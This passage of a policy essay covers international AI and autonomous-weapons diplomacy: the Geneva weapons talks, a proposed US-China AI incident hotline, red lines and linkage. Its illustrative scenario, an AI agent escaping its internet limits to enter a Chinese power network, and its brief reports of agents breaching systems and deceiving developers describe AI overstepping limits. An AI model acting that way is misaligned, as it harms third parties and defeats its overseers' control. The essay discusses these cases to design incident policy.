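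Outsiders could partly measure what happened next. FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China, and found that their break-ins fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 a month by May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the deal. FireEye also credited public exposure of the hackers, the American charges and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces. Some of the work probably moved from the army to more careful hackers at China's intelligence ministry, in which case the count exaggerates the decline.

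The restraint didn't last. By late 2018 American officials were saying publicly that China was breaking its promise, and the Justice Department had charged two more alleged hackers, this time with links to the intelligence ministry. The two countries were then in a trade war, so China had less to gain from pleasing the United States.

The threat of sanctions seems to have brought China to an agreement, though the earlier talks had at least made clear what the Americans wanted. The G20, which includes both countries, then endorsed a similar ban on commercial cyber theft in November 2015. No similar threat backs the AI dialogue. Outsiders also couldn't easily count violations of a promise about internal AI models the way FireEye counted break-ins.

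### Autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2026

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. Its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Some of these weapons don't use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous, because a person still chooses the target.

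Campaigners got governments to begin talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A formal expert group took over in 2017. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people must remain responsible for using them. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) reported that the next attempt to go further failed in December 2021 because several states, including the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel, opposed a ban.

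In 2023 the convention's members gave the experts three years to work out the elements of an "instrument", which could mean a treaty or a voluntary text. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that this committed the talks to low ambition until 2026, the year by which the UN secretary-general wanted a finished treaty.

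Much of the work since then has been about definitions. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a long argument in 2025 over whether an autonomous weapon must be able to identify, select and engage a target, or only to select and engage one. India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three, partly to keep guided missiles out of the talks. Most other states thought this would leave out too many weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the definition, while most states feared it would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property.

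The experts did make some progress. Bruun and colleagues report growing support for banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest. Most states also accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", although they disagreed about whether the law already requires it. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 members that they were ready to negotiate.

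The General Assembly, which can vote, put more pressure on the holdouts. It has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and in May 2025 it held two days of consultations in New York with 96 states. But its votes can't make a government want rules. The United States voted for a separate resolution on military AI in 2024 but against it in 2025, saying that the resolution risked leading to global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

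By August 2026 the experts had a draft. In a working paper for the group, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, but only after American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours changing the text. According to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, they removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

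### How a few states can hold back the rest

The convention's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November without an agreement to negotiate one.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording of the proposal weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports describe the same outcome.

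| Stage | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "negotiate" and "protocol" in brackets beside weaker alternatives |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
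| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, by consensus, that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, by consensus |

The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. The majority could insist on its own text and get no agreement, or weaken the text until the last objector accepted it. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind, so it could wait while the others made concessions.

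States can also use procedure to obstruct talks. Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. Two years earlier, it had refused to confirm the rules for the annual meeting unless they restricted observers, so delegates had to meet informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

The rule also makes it hard to tell who opposes a proposal. Diplomats said Russia deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays reporting by *The Guardian*. But the United States was also reluctant to commit to a binding protocol, and South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. Governments with such reservations can let Russia take the blame when the talks produce no binding protocol.

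Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that same week, and the American delegation told the conference that the two had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons. After the meeting, Bessent described an understanding on military AI. The US government was evidently more comfortable with an unwritten understanding with one rival than with a treaty.

A new protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so Russia did not need a veto to avoid new obligations. It probably wanted to prevent a treaty altogether, because a treaty makes it easier to condemn even countries that don't join.

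However, there are good reasons to keep the rule. Military powers take part because nobody can outvote them, and a treaty without these powers would not cover many of the weapons that matter. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 most states still considered the convention the best place for the talks. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC said that the November conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

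Chatham House warns that the UN's reliance on consensus could produce similarly weak agreements on AI in general. In the US-China dialogue, each side also has a veto, but neither can let a third country take the blame for blocking an agreement, and they don't have to satisfy 126 other countries.

### Treaties made somewhere else

Two earlier campaigns avoided the consensus rule by moving negotiations outside the weapons convention. In May 1996 the convention's members tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised delegates at a conference in Ottawa by inviting them back to sign a ban by the end of 1997. The states that wanted a ban met in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay before the treaty took effect, but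 it couldn't block the text and got neither. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty.

Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode at first and kill people later. After members of the weapons convention failed to agree on negotiations in November 2006, Norway invited willing states to Oslo. Those states began talks in February 2007 and adopted a ban in Dublin 15 months later.

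Both treaties left out countries with some of the largest stocks, including the United States, Russia and China. Russia has used cluster munitions widely in Ukraine, and the United States sent them to Ukraine in 2023. The bans still changed a good deal. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the United States, which never joined, has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. But a treaty that depends on shame is vulnerable when members feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. ThePrint mentions this setback as background to the talks on autonomous weapons.

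Work continued inside the forum after states left it. In 2011 the United States tried to get the weapons convention to adopt a weaker protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 states rejected it because it would have made the newer ones look acceptable. Because the convention required consensus, their opposition blocked the protocol, and the requirement unusually protected the stricter rule.

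A treaty on autonomous weapons made elsewhere could draw on the 163 states that, according to the ICRC, supported a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October 2026. It might shame others who use these weapons, especially after one killed civilians in public view. This route looks much less useful for advanced AI. Countries without a leading AI company could promise not to train dangerous models, but few of them could train one anyway, and it is hard to shame a company over a model that nobody outside it has seen.

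### What the talks were good for

Defenders of long talks think states need common terms and working relationships before they can agree on anything difficult. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, took this view of the November result. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that she called it a "significant achievement" because states now had a mandate to develop an instrument within two years, and the experts could still recommend making it binding. In 2014, states had not even agreed to discuss the wording of an instrument.

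The cyber talks support her to some extent. They survived the 2017 breakdown because officials still had agreed norms to return to, and governments have since cited those norms when blaming others for attacks. The expert group on autonomous weapons produced similar material. If a government proposes a treaty outside the convention in 2027, its lawyers can build on the group's work on what "human control" might mean.

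Critics think the talks mostly relieve governments of pressure to do more. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said the conference had put off the problem for another two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The campaigner Max Tegmark said states were content to keep talking while the weapons enabled atrocities. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, argued before the conference that governments lacked political will rather than insight, and that the forum had probably "exhausted its usefulness".

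The speed of the earlier bans supports the critics' case. According to RBC-Ukraine, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the conference that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, and rejected an American suggestion to spend five years on the mandate. But the negotiators in 2007 had already learned a lot about cluster munitions from years of meetings, so the full process took longer than 15 months.

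The convention's members have not adopted a new protocol restricting a weapon in the past 30 years. They did agree in 2003 on a binding protocol about clearing unexploded munitions, which suggests that they can still make rules if no country has to give up a weapon.

Critics and defenders can also both be right about the same meeting. A Mexican diplomat might go to Geneva to prepare a treaty, while a Russian one goes to prevent one. The shared terms they develop will help with a treaty if political conditions change, but until then the Russian delegation can keep discussing them.

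### How to tell progress from delay

More meetings and longer reports can't settle whether talks lead to rules, because both sides of the argument expect them. Growing support among states that already wanted rules isn't much better as evidence. In 2025, 42 states were on record as ready to negotiate some kind of instrument, and in 2026, 98 were on record as wanting a binding one. Governments were endorsing different things in the two counts, and Russia's position hardly moved in any case.

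A more informative test is which side makes concessions. If talks build agreement, the reluctant states should gradually accept terms they once rejected. There are a few signs of this. According to Antena 3, China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were open to one. But other evidence fits the critics' account better. On the last night in Geneva, almost all the recorded concessions came from the majority, and the American and Russian changes in September had also weakened the text.

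What governments do outside the talks can also show whether they want rules. A state that believes in the talks might hold back a weapon while they continue, as the nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958. A state that wants delay would deploy the weapon and cite the talks as a reason not to make rules elsewhere. Internal instructions to delegations would be the best evidence of intent, but historians usually have to wait decades to see them.

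After the weapons convention failed to ban landmines in 1996 and to start talks on cluster munitions in 2006, other states began their own process within months. A clear failure may therefore have helped more than a weak agreement would have. If the states that wanted a binding protocol now wait until 2028 because the experts still have a mandate, the November result will have reduced the pressure for one, even if nobody intended that. But the Geneva talks will have been more useful than critics allow if those states start negotiating elsewhere and reuse the experts' wording.

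The US-China AI dialogue is too new to judge in this way, but some of the same evidence should appear fairly soon. The two governments could agree on what counts as an incident, send each other a warning that embarrasses the sender, or change how they test models after comparing methods. Any of these would be better evidence of progress than another round of meetings. It would be a bad sign if officials in either country began citing the dialogue as a reason to postpone rules for their own companies.

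## What could make advanced AI a diplomatic priority

Some proposals for making advanced AI a diplomatic priority would give officials the knowledge and staff they lack. Others would make cooperation more attractive to states that prefer to compete, or give smaller states more influence. The US-China incident channel is the furthest along because the two governments have already agreed to it. It mainly addresses the lack of a tested way for either government to explain an AI accident to the other, and they could use it while continuing to compete.

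### What the incident channel still lacks

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed such a channel more than two years before the governments announced one. Ruhl modeled it on the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. He also suggested giving notice of major training runs, which would be a much bigger concession. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Amodei asked the Security Council in September 2026 for international reporting of serious safety incidents.

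Both governments say they agreed to "establish" a channel, but Ng describes only an agreement in principle to explore one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements did not specify which incidents would qualify, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

Experts disagree about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected warnings to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, because OpenAI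 found no evidence that its agent had reached individual patients' records.

China and the United States already have similar ideas of what counts as a catastrophe. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines one as an event that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars of damage. This definition is consistent with the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. But a warning sent after dozens of deaths may come too late to help.

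Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a test that can raise the alarm earlier. Its first three questions are, in order, whether AI caused the incident, whether existing rules exclude it, and whether it belongs to a short list of events that always count. The list covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control by the developer. Further questions cover repeated incidents, severity, spread across borders and near misses. The idea of an automatic list comes from the International Health Regulations, which require governments to report any case of smallpox.

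When Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten incidents, five warranted international coordination, two a lesser alert, and three no international response. One of those three involved military targeting with AI and was ruled out because existing rules exclude military systems. That exclusion would be a serious gap in a channel between Washington and Beijing.

Governments can share information about AI incidents only if they learn of them. Triolo said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. According to Gomez and colleagues, SB 53 and the EU AI Act mostly require companies to report only after harm has occurred. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) called for a legal duty to report AI incidents that could threaten national security. Companies may resist because a report could be used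 against them in court. However, a supporter of a US federal database told Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*) that taking part would help a company prove it had acted reasonably.

Staffing is also unsettled. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren proposed a coordinating group supported by technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. They based it on the regular talks between the two countries' armed forces about safety at sea. Their plan includes shared definitions and a joint review after each incident, which would fill two of the gaps.

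Protecting secrets may be the hardest part of running the channel, since an honest warning reveals some of them. Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

### One alert, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased AI agent, and the agent gets past the limits on its internet access and enters the maintenance network of a Chinese electricity company. Nobody ordered the intrusion, and it doesn't interrupt the power supply. The times below are invented.

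| Hours after the intrusion | What happens | What has to be in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Chinese company spots the intruder and tells its regulator | Monitoring and a duty to report |
| 3 | The American company notices odd traffic and stops the test | Logs that the agent has not altered |
| 8 | It traces the traffic to China and tells the US government | A duty to report, or goodwill |
| 11 | Officials decide that Beijing should know | An agreed list of triggers |
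| 14 | Security agencies approve the message | A standard form that limits what it reveals |
| 15 | An American official calls Beijing | Someone with permission to answer |

Chinese officials have by then spent 14 hours looking at hostile code in a power network, apparently from the United States, without an explanation.

The delay at hour 8 could be much longer. With nobody hurt, the company might have to report the incident under SB 53 only if the agent had deceived it to get around its controls. The report would go to a California emergency office, normally within 15 days. Under the test by Gomez and colleagues, the developer's loss of control would be enough to call for an immediate warning.

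The message could be short. It would say that the intrusion was an accident and that the company had stopped the test, and list the internet addresses and pieces of code involved. It could leave out the model's abilities and the flaw that let it escape. Even a message this limited might cause an argument in Washington if American spies were using the same way into the Chinese network.

A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so Beijing is more likely to believe a message that its own engineers can check against their records and that arrives before China has complained. If the company had to report the traffic within an hour of noticing it, and officials took one hour to apply the list and another to approve the form, the call could come at about hour 6.

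Even with a hotline, a call may go unanswered. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls after a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which can take days. *Call Me Maybe*, a review of hotlines in general, also acknowledges that the evidence for them is thin. Still, a hotline costs little to set up and would be worth having if it worked in even a few crises.

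### Narrow agreements and texts drafted in advance

Amodei suggested that the Security Council start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX. He also wanted evaluations that keep pace with AI, and common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. This approach is meant to help rival governments cooperate by focusing on dangers from which none of them expects to gain.

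The ban would add less than it seems to, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any method. The convention does not specify what governments should require of a company whose model could help a terrorist. A more useful agreement would require governments to test models for this ability before release and to make sellers of synthetic DNA check their orders. The Council set a precedent with resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. The United States may also offer some support, since Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention using AI.

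*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, warns against such agreements, noting that the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history after signing the convention. This is a strong objection to trusting governments' promises about their own secret programmes, but a weaker one to rules on commercial models and DNA orders, which outsiders can observe more easily.

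Common testing standards would give officials in different countries comparable facts. Some Chinese companies would have to change their practices, because only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia figures cited in a Jewish World Review column. But detailed tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons themselves contain dangerous knowledge, and developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen.

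Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) expects rapid progress only once the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. It notes that the 2007–08 financial crisis led to the creation of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. Chatham House therefore wants states to draft crisis agreements now and decide on enforcement and cost-sharing when they approve them. Having a draft ready helped after Chernobyl, but negotiators of the pandemic agreement also postponed their hardest question and are still arguing about it. The Financial Stability Board could also extend its own emergency arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, which would not require a treaty.

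### Red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI to ban everywhere, with robust enforcement. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes private sessions where participants looked for diplomatic routes to measurable, enforceable red lines.

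A red line can appeal to rivals if neither expects to benefit from crossing it. In September 2026, two members of an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University published some of the most concrete proposals for such red lines. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted to bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on such systems or on strategically important infrastructure. AsiaOne reports that neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

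Governments can accept the same red line and mean different things by it. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so the two countries can't use the phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI already has this weakness, because Bessent's wording of it varied.

The Global Call's deadline is weeks away, and the clearest red line that both leading powers have put in writing is the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons. Short deadlines can help campaigners get attention, but missing one lets opponents say the idea has failed.

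### Middle powers, the G20 and the next summit

Middle powers have some leverage over advanced AI. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals. These countries could jointly require tests for models sold in their markets. A more ambitious step would be to supply these goods only to buyers that make safety commitments. In Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued more generally that middle powers should act together instead of each bargaining alone with a great power.

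However, several of the countries with leverage have aligned themselves with Washington. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Singapore all signed the American declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026, VOA reports. If they used those supply chains to put pressure on American companies, they would risk losing access to American models and chips. Common tests are therefore a more realistic aim than a threat to withhold supplies.

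Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council in September that his country would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, so neither Washington nor Beijing could dismiss it as a group that serves the other. Britain could also raise AI incidents with Bessent at the G20 finance ministers' meetings, a setting he knows. The Financial Stability Board reports to the G20, so an agreement on AI-related financial shocks might be possible.

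But the G20 works by consensus, and Trump has promised to oppose global regulation. "AI at the centre" could also come to mean promoting growth and investment, as happened in the G7. Britain would probably have to choose one modest commitment early and focus its influence on that.

Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027 and could ask governments to return to the risk thresholds they discussed in Seoul, though no permanent staff would follow up on their promises. Some experts would rather build on the UN. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose contributors came mostly from Chinese institutions and companies, proposes a UN-centred system. This would give poorer states more say, but the United States has rejected this kind of arrangement more firmly than any other.

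### Trained diplomats and expert contacts

Better-prepared officials could achieve more at the meetings that already take place. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's programme for diplomats offers briefings and helps governments preserve knowledge when officials or host countries change. Singer (2026), of the US think tank the Carnegie Endowment, wants technical experts from AI companies to inform the talks, provided that officials remember that the companies have their own interests.

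Unofficial contacts can continue when governments stop talking. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began in 2019, and supporters say it helped lead to the Lima understanding. It continued through a gap of more than two years in official talks on AI after May 2024. Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese centre that co-hosts the dialogue, called its survival remarkable. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe similar work in Shanghai and Beijing, where they tested ideas about loss of control before an official summit.

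ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by a veteran US diplomat, says that past official efforts turned into exchanges of grievances or were derailed by unrelated issues. Experts who already know each other can at least prepare an agenda, but they can't make a president want an agreement, and a government can easily praise unofficial talks while ignoring the experts' advice. Responsibility for the subject is also clearer in China, where it belongs to the foreign ministry's arms control department, than in Washington, where it is spread over several agencies. Training people in AI issues helps less if none of them has a long-term job working on those issues.

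### Trading safety for something else

Governments could use issue linkage to try to change the incentive to compete. For example, the United States could license more chips for China, or China could guarantee supplies of rare earths, in exchange for commitments on AI safety.

The earlier low-risk example shows how this might work. Each state was 6 better off racing, whatever its rival did. Suppose each now promises the other a trade concession if the other restrains its AI development. The concession is worth 8 to the state that receives it and costs the giver 3. If both hold back, each gets 8 − 3 = 5. If only one races, it gains 6 but loses the concession and must still grant one to its rival, so it gets 6 − 3 = 3. Restraint is also better if the rival races, because a state that holds back gets −14 + 8 = −6, while one that races gets −8. The trade works because receiving the concession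 is worth more than racing (8 against 6), but only if each state can check what the other has done.

Chips may be a poor thing to offer China in a deal. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it built up its own industry, according to The Straits Times. Extra export licences might therefore secure little restraint, and the chips would help China in an AI race if the deal collapsed. Deals on farm goods and tariffs carry less of that danger. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that agricultural trade was relatively easy to advance and could build trust.

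Linkage also exposes safety talks to disputes about other issues. In August 2022 China suspended climate and military talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Making incident warnings part of any such bargain would be unwise, because governments would need the warnings most when relations were bad.

### Voters and AI company staff

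Domestic pressure could change what leaders want, which better briefings and meetings can't do on their own. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. VOA reports that the US representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Few politicians have gone that far. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

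Public pressure has influenced arms control before. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, many of them calling for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and five years later Reagan signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. Historians still disagree about how much the movement contributed, since the change of leadership in Moscow also mattered a great deal.

Employees of AI companies have influence because they know what happens inside the company and are hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google let the contract expire, but other companies took over the work. Protests at one laboratory could similarly move advanced AI development to another.

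This pressure is uneven, which is the more serious difficulty for diplomacy. American voters can punish a government, and American staff can speak to reporters, with much less risk than their counterparts in China. If the pressure leads only to limits on American companies, critics will say that it helps China. Campaigners would help diplomacy more by asking candidates to seek an international agreement as well as rules at home. American CFC producers sought an international agreement once they faced restrictions that foreign competitors did not.

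### Dates to watch

| Proposal | Sign of progress | When to look |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments name a contact office, define an incident and test the line | 25 September 2027, a year after the announcement |
| Rules on AI and biological weapons | Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agree on duties concerning AI models | Their next review conference, due by the end of 2027 |
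| Common testing | American and Chinese testers report using the same test | The UN Dialogue in New York, May 2027 |
| Texts for a crisis | A group of governments publishes a draft agreement | End of 2027 |
| Red lines | The leading powers put a new limit in writing | 31 December 2026, the campaign's own deadline |
| Middle powers and the G20 | Leaders, including those of the US and China, accept a commitment on tests or incidents | The 2027 G20 summit |
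| Next AI summit | Governments adopt specific risk thresholds | Geneva, 2027 |
| Diplomats and experts | The United States gives one office lasting responsibility, and the same officials attend several rounds | End of 2027 |
| Issue linkage | An extension of the trade truce includes AI safety commitments | 10 January 2027, when the truce expires |
| Domestic pressure | A congressional committee approves a duty to report AI incidents to the federal government | End of 2027 |

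### The case against raising the priority now

Some people who support talks on AI think governments should stop short of a treaty. The R Street Institute cites the naval treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. When Japan withdrew in 1934, the other members had designed their fleets around limits their rival no longer accepted. The institute also argues that AI has no measure equivalent to warship tonnage, and that outsiders couldn't tell a research programme that obeyed a treaty from one that broke it.

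Rules written early can also fit the technology badly. SB 53's main threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that this threshold would exclude a breach that caused moderate harm. An expiry date can limit this problem. In 1899 governments banned dropping explosives from balloons for only five years, partly because an American delegate argued that better aircraft might one day aim more precisely. But a temporary rule can lapse when states need it most. Several major powers did not renew the balloon ban in 1907, a few years before aircraft bombed cities in the First World War.

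Making AI a higher diplomatic priority could also put security agencies in charge of it. The American atomic energy law of 1946 made most information about the bomb secret, even from Britain, which had helped to build it. If agencies treated AI safety research the same way, scientists would find it harder to check one another's work, and poorer countries would learn even less about the risks. There are signs of security agencies taking charge in both the United States and China. Frudd reports that the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The same month, China's minister of state security wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role in war to a key one.

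Describing AI as a threat can also worsen rivalry. In November Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and blamed them for any AI-based attack, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. He said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. An official who accepted his account would see the risk of AI as a reason to race China.

These objections are strongest against limits on development and weak against a contact office, a shared definition of an incident or a diplomat who understands how companies test models, since none of these would hold back either country. Officials who want to go further could lower the risk of hardening the rivalry by discussing accidents that either side might cause, as the Brookings-Tsinghua experts did, rather than what a rival might do with the technology.
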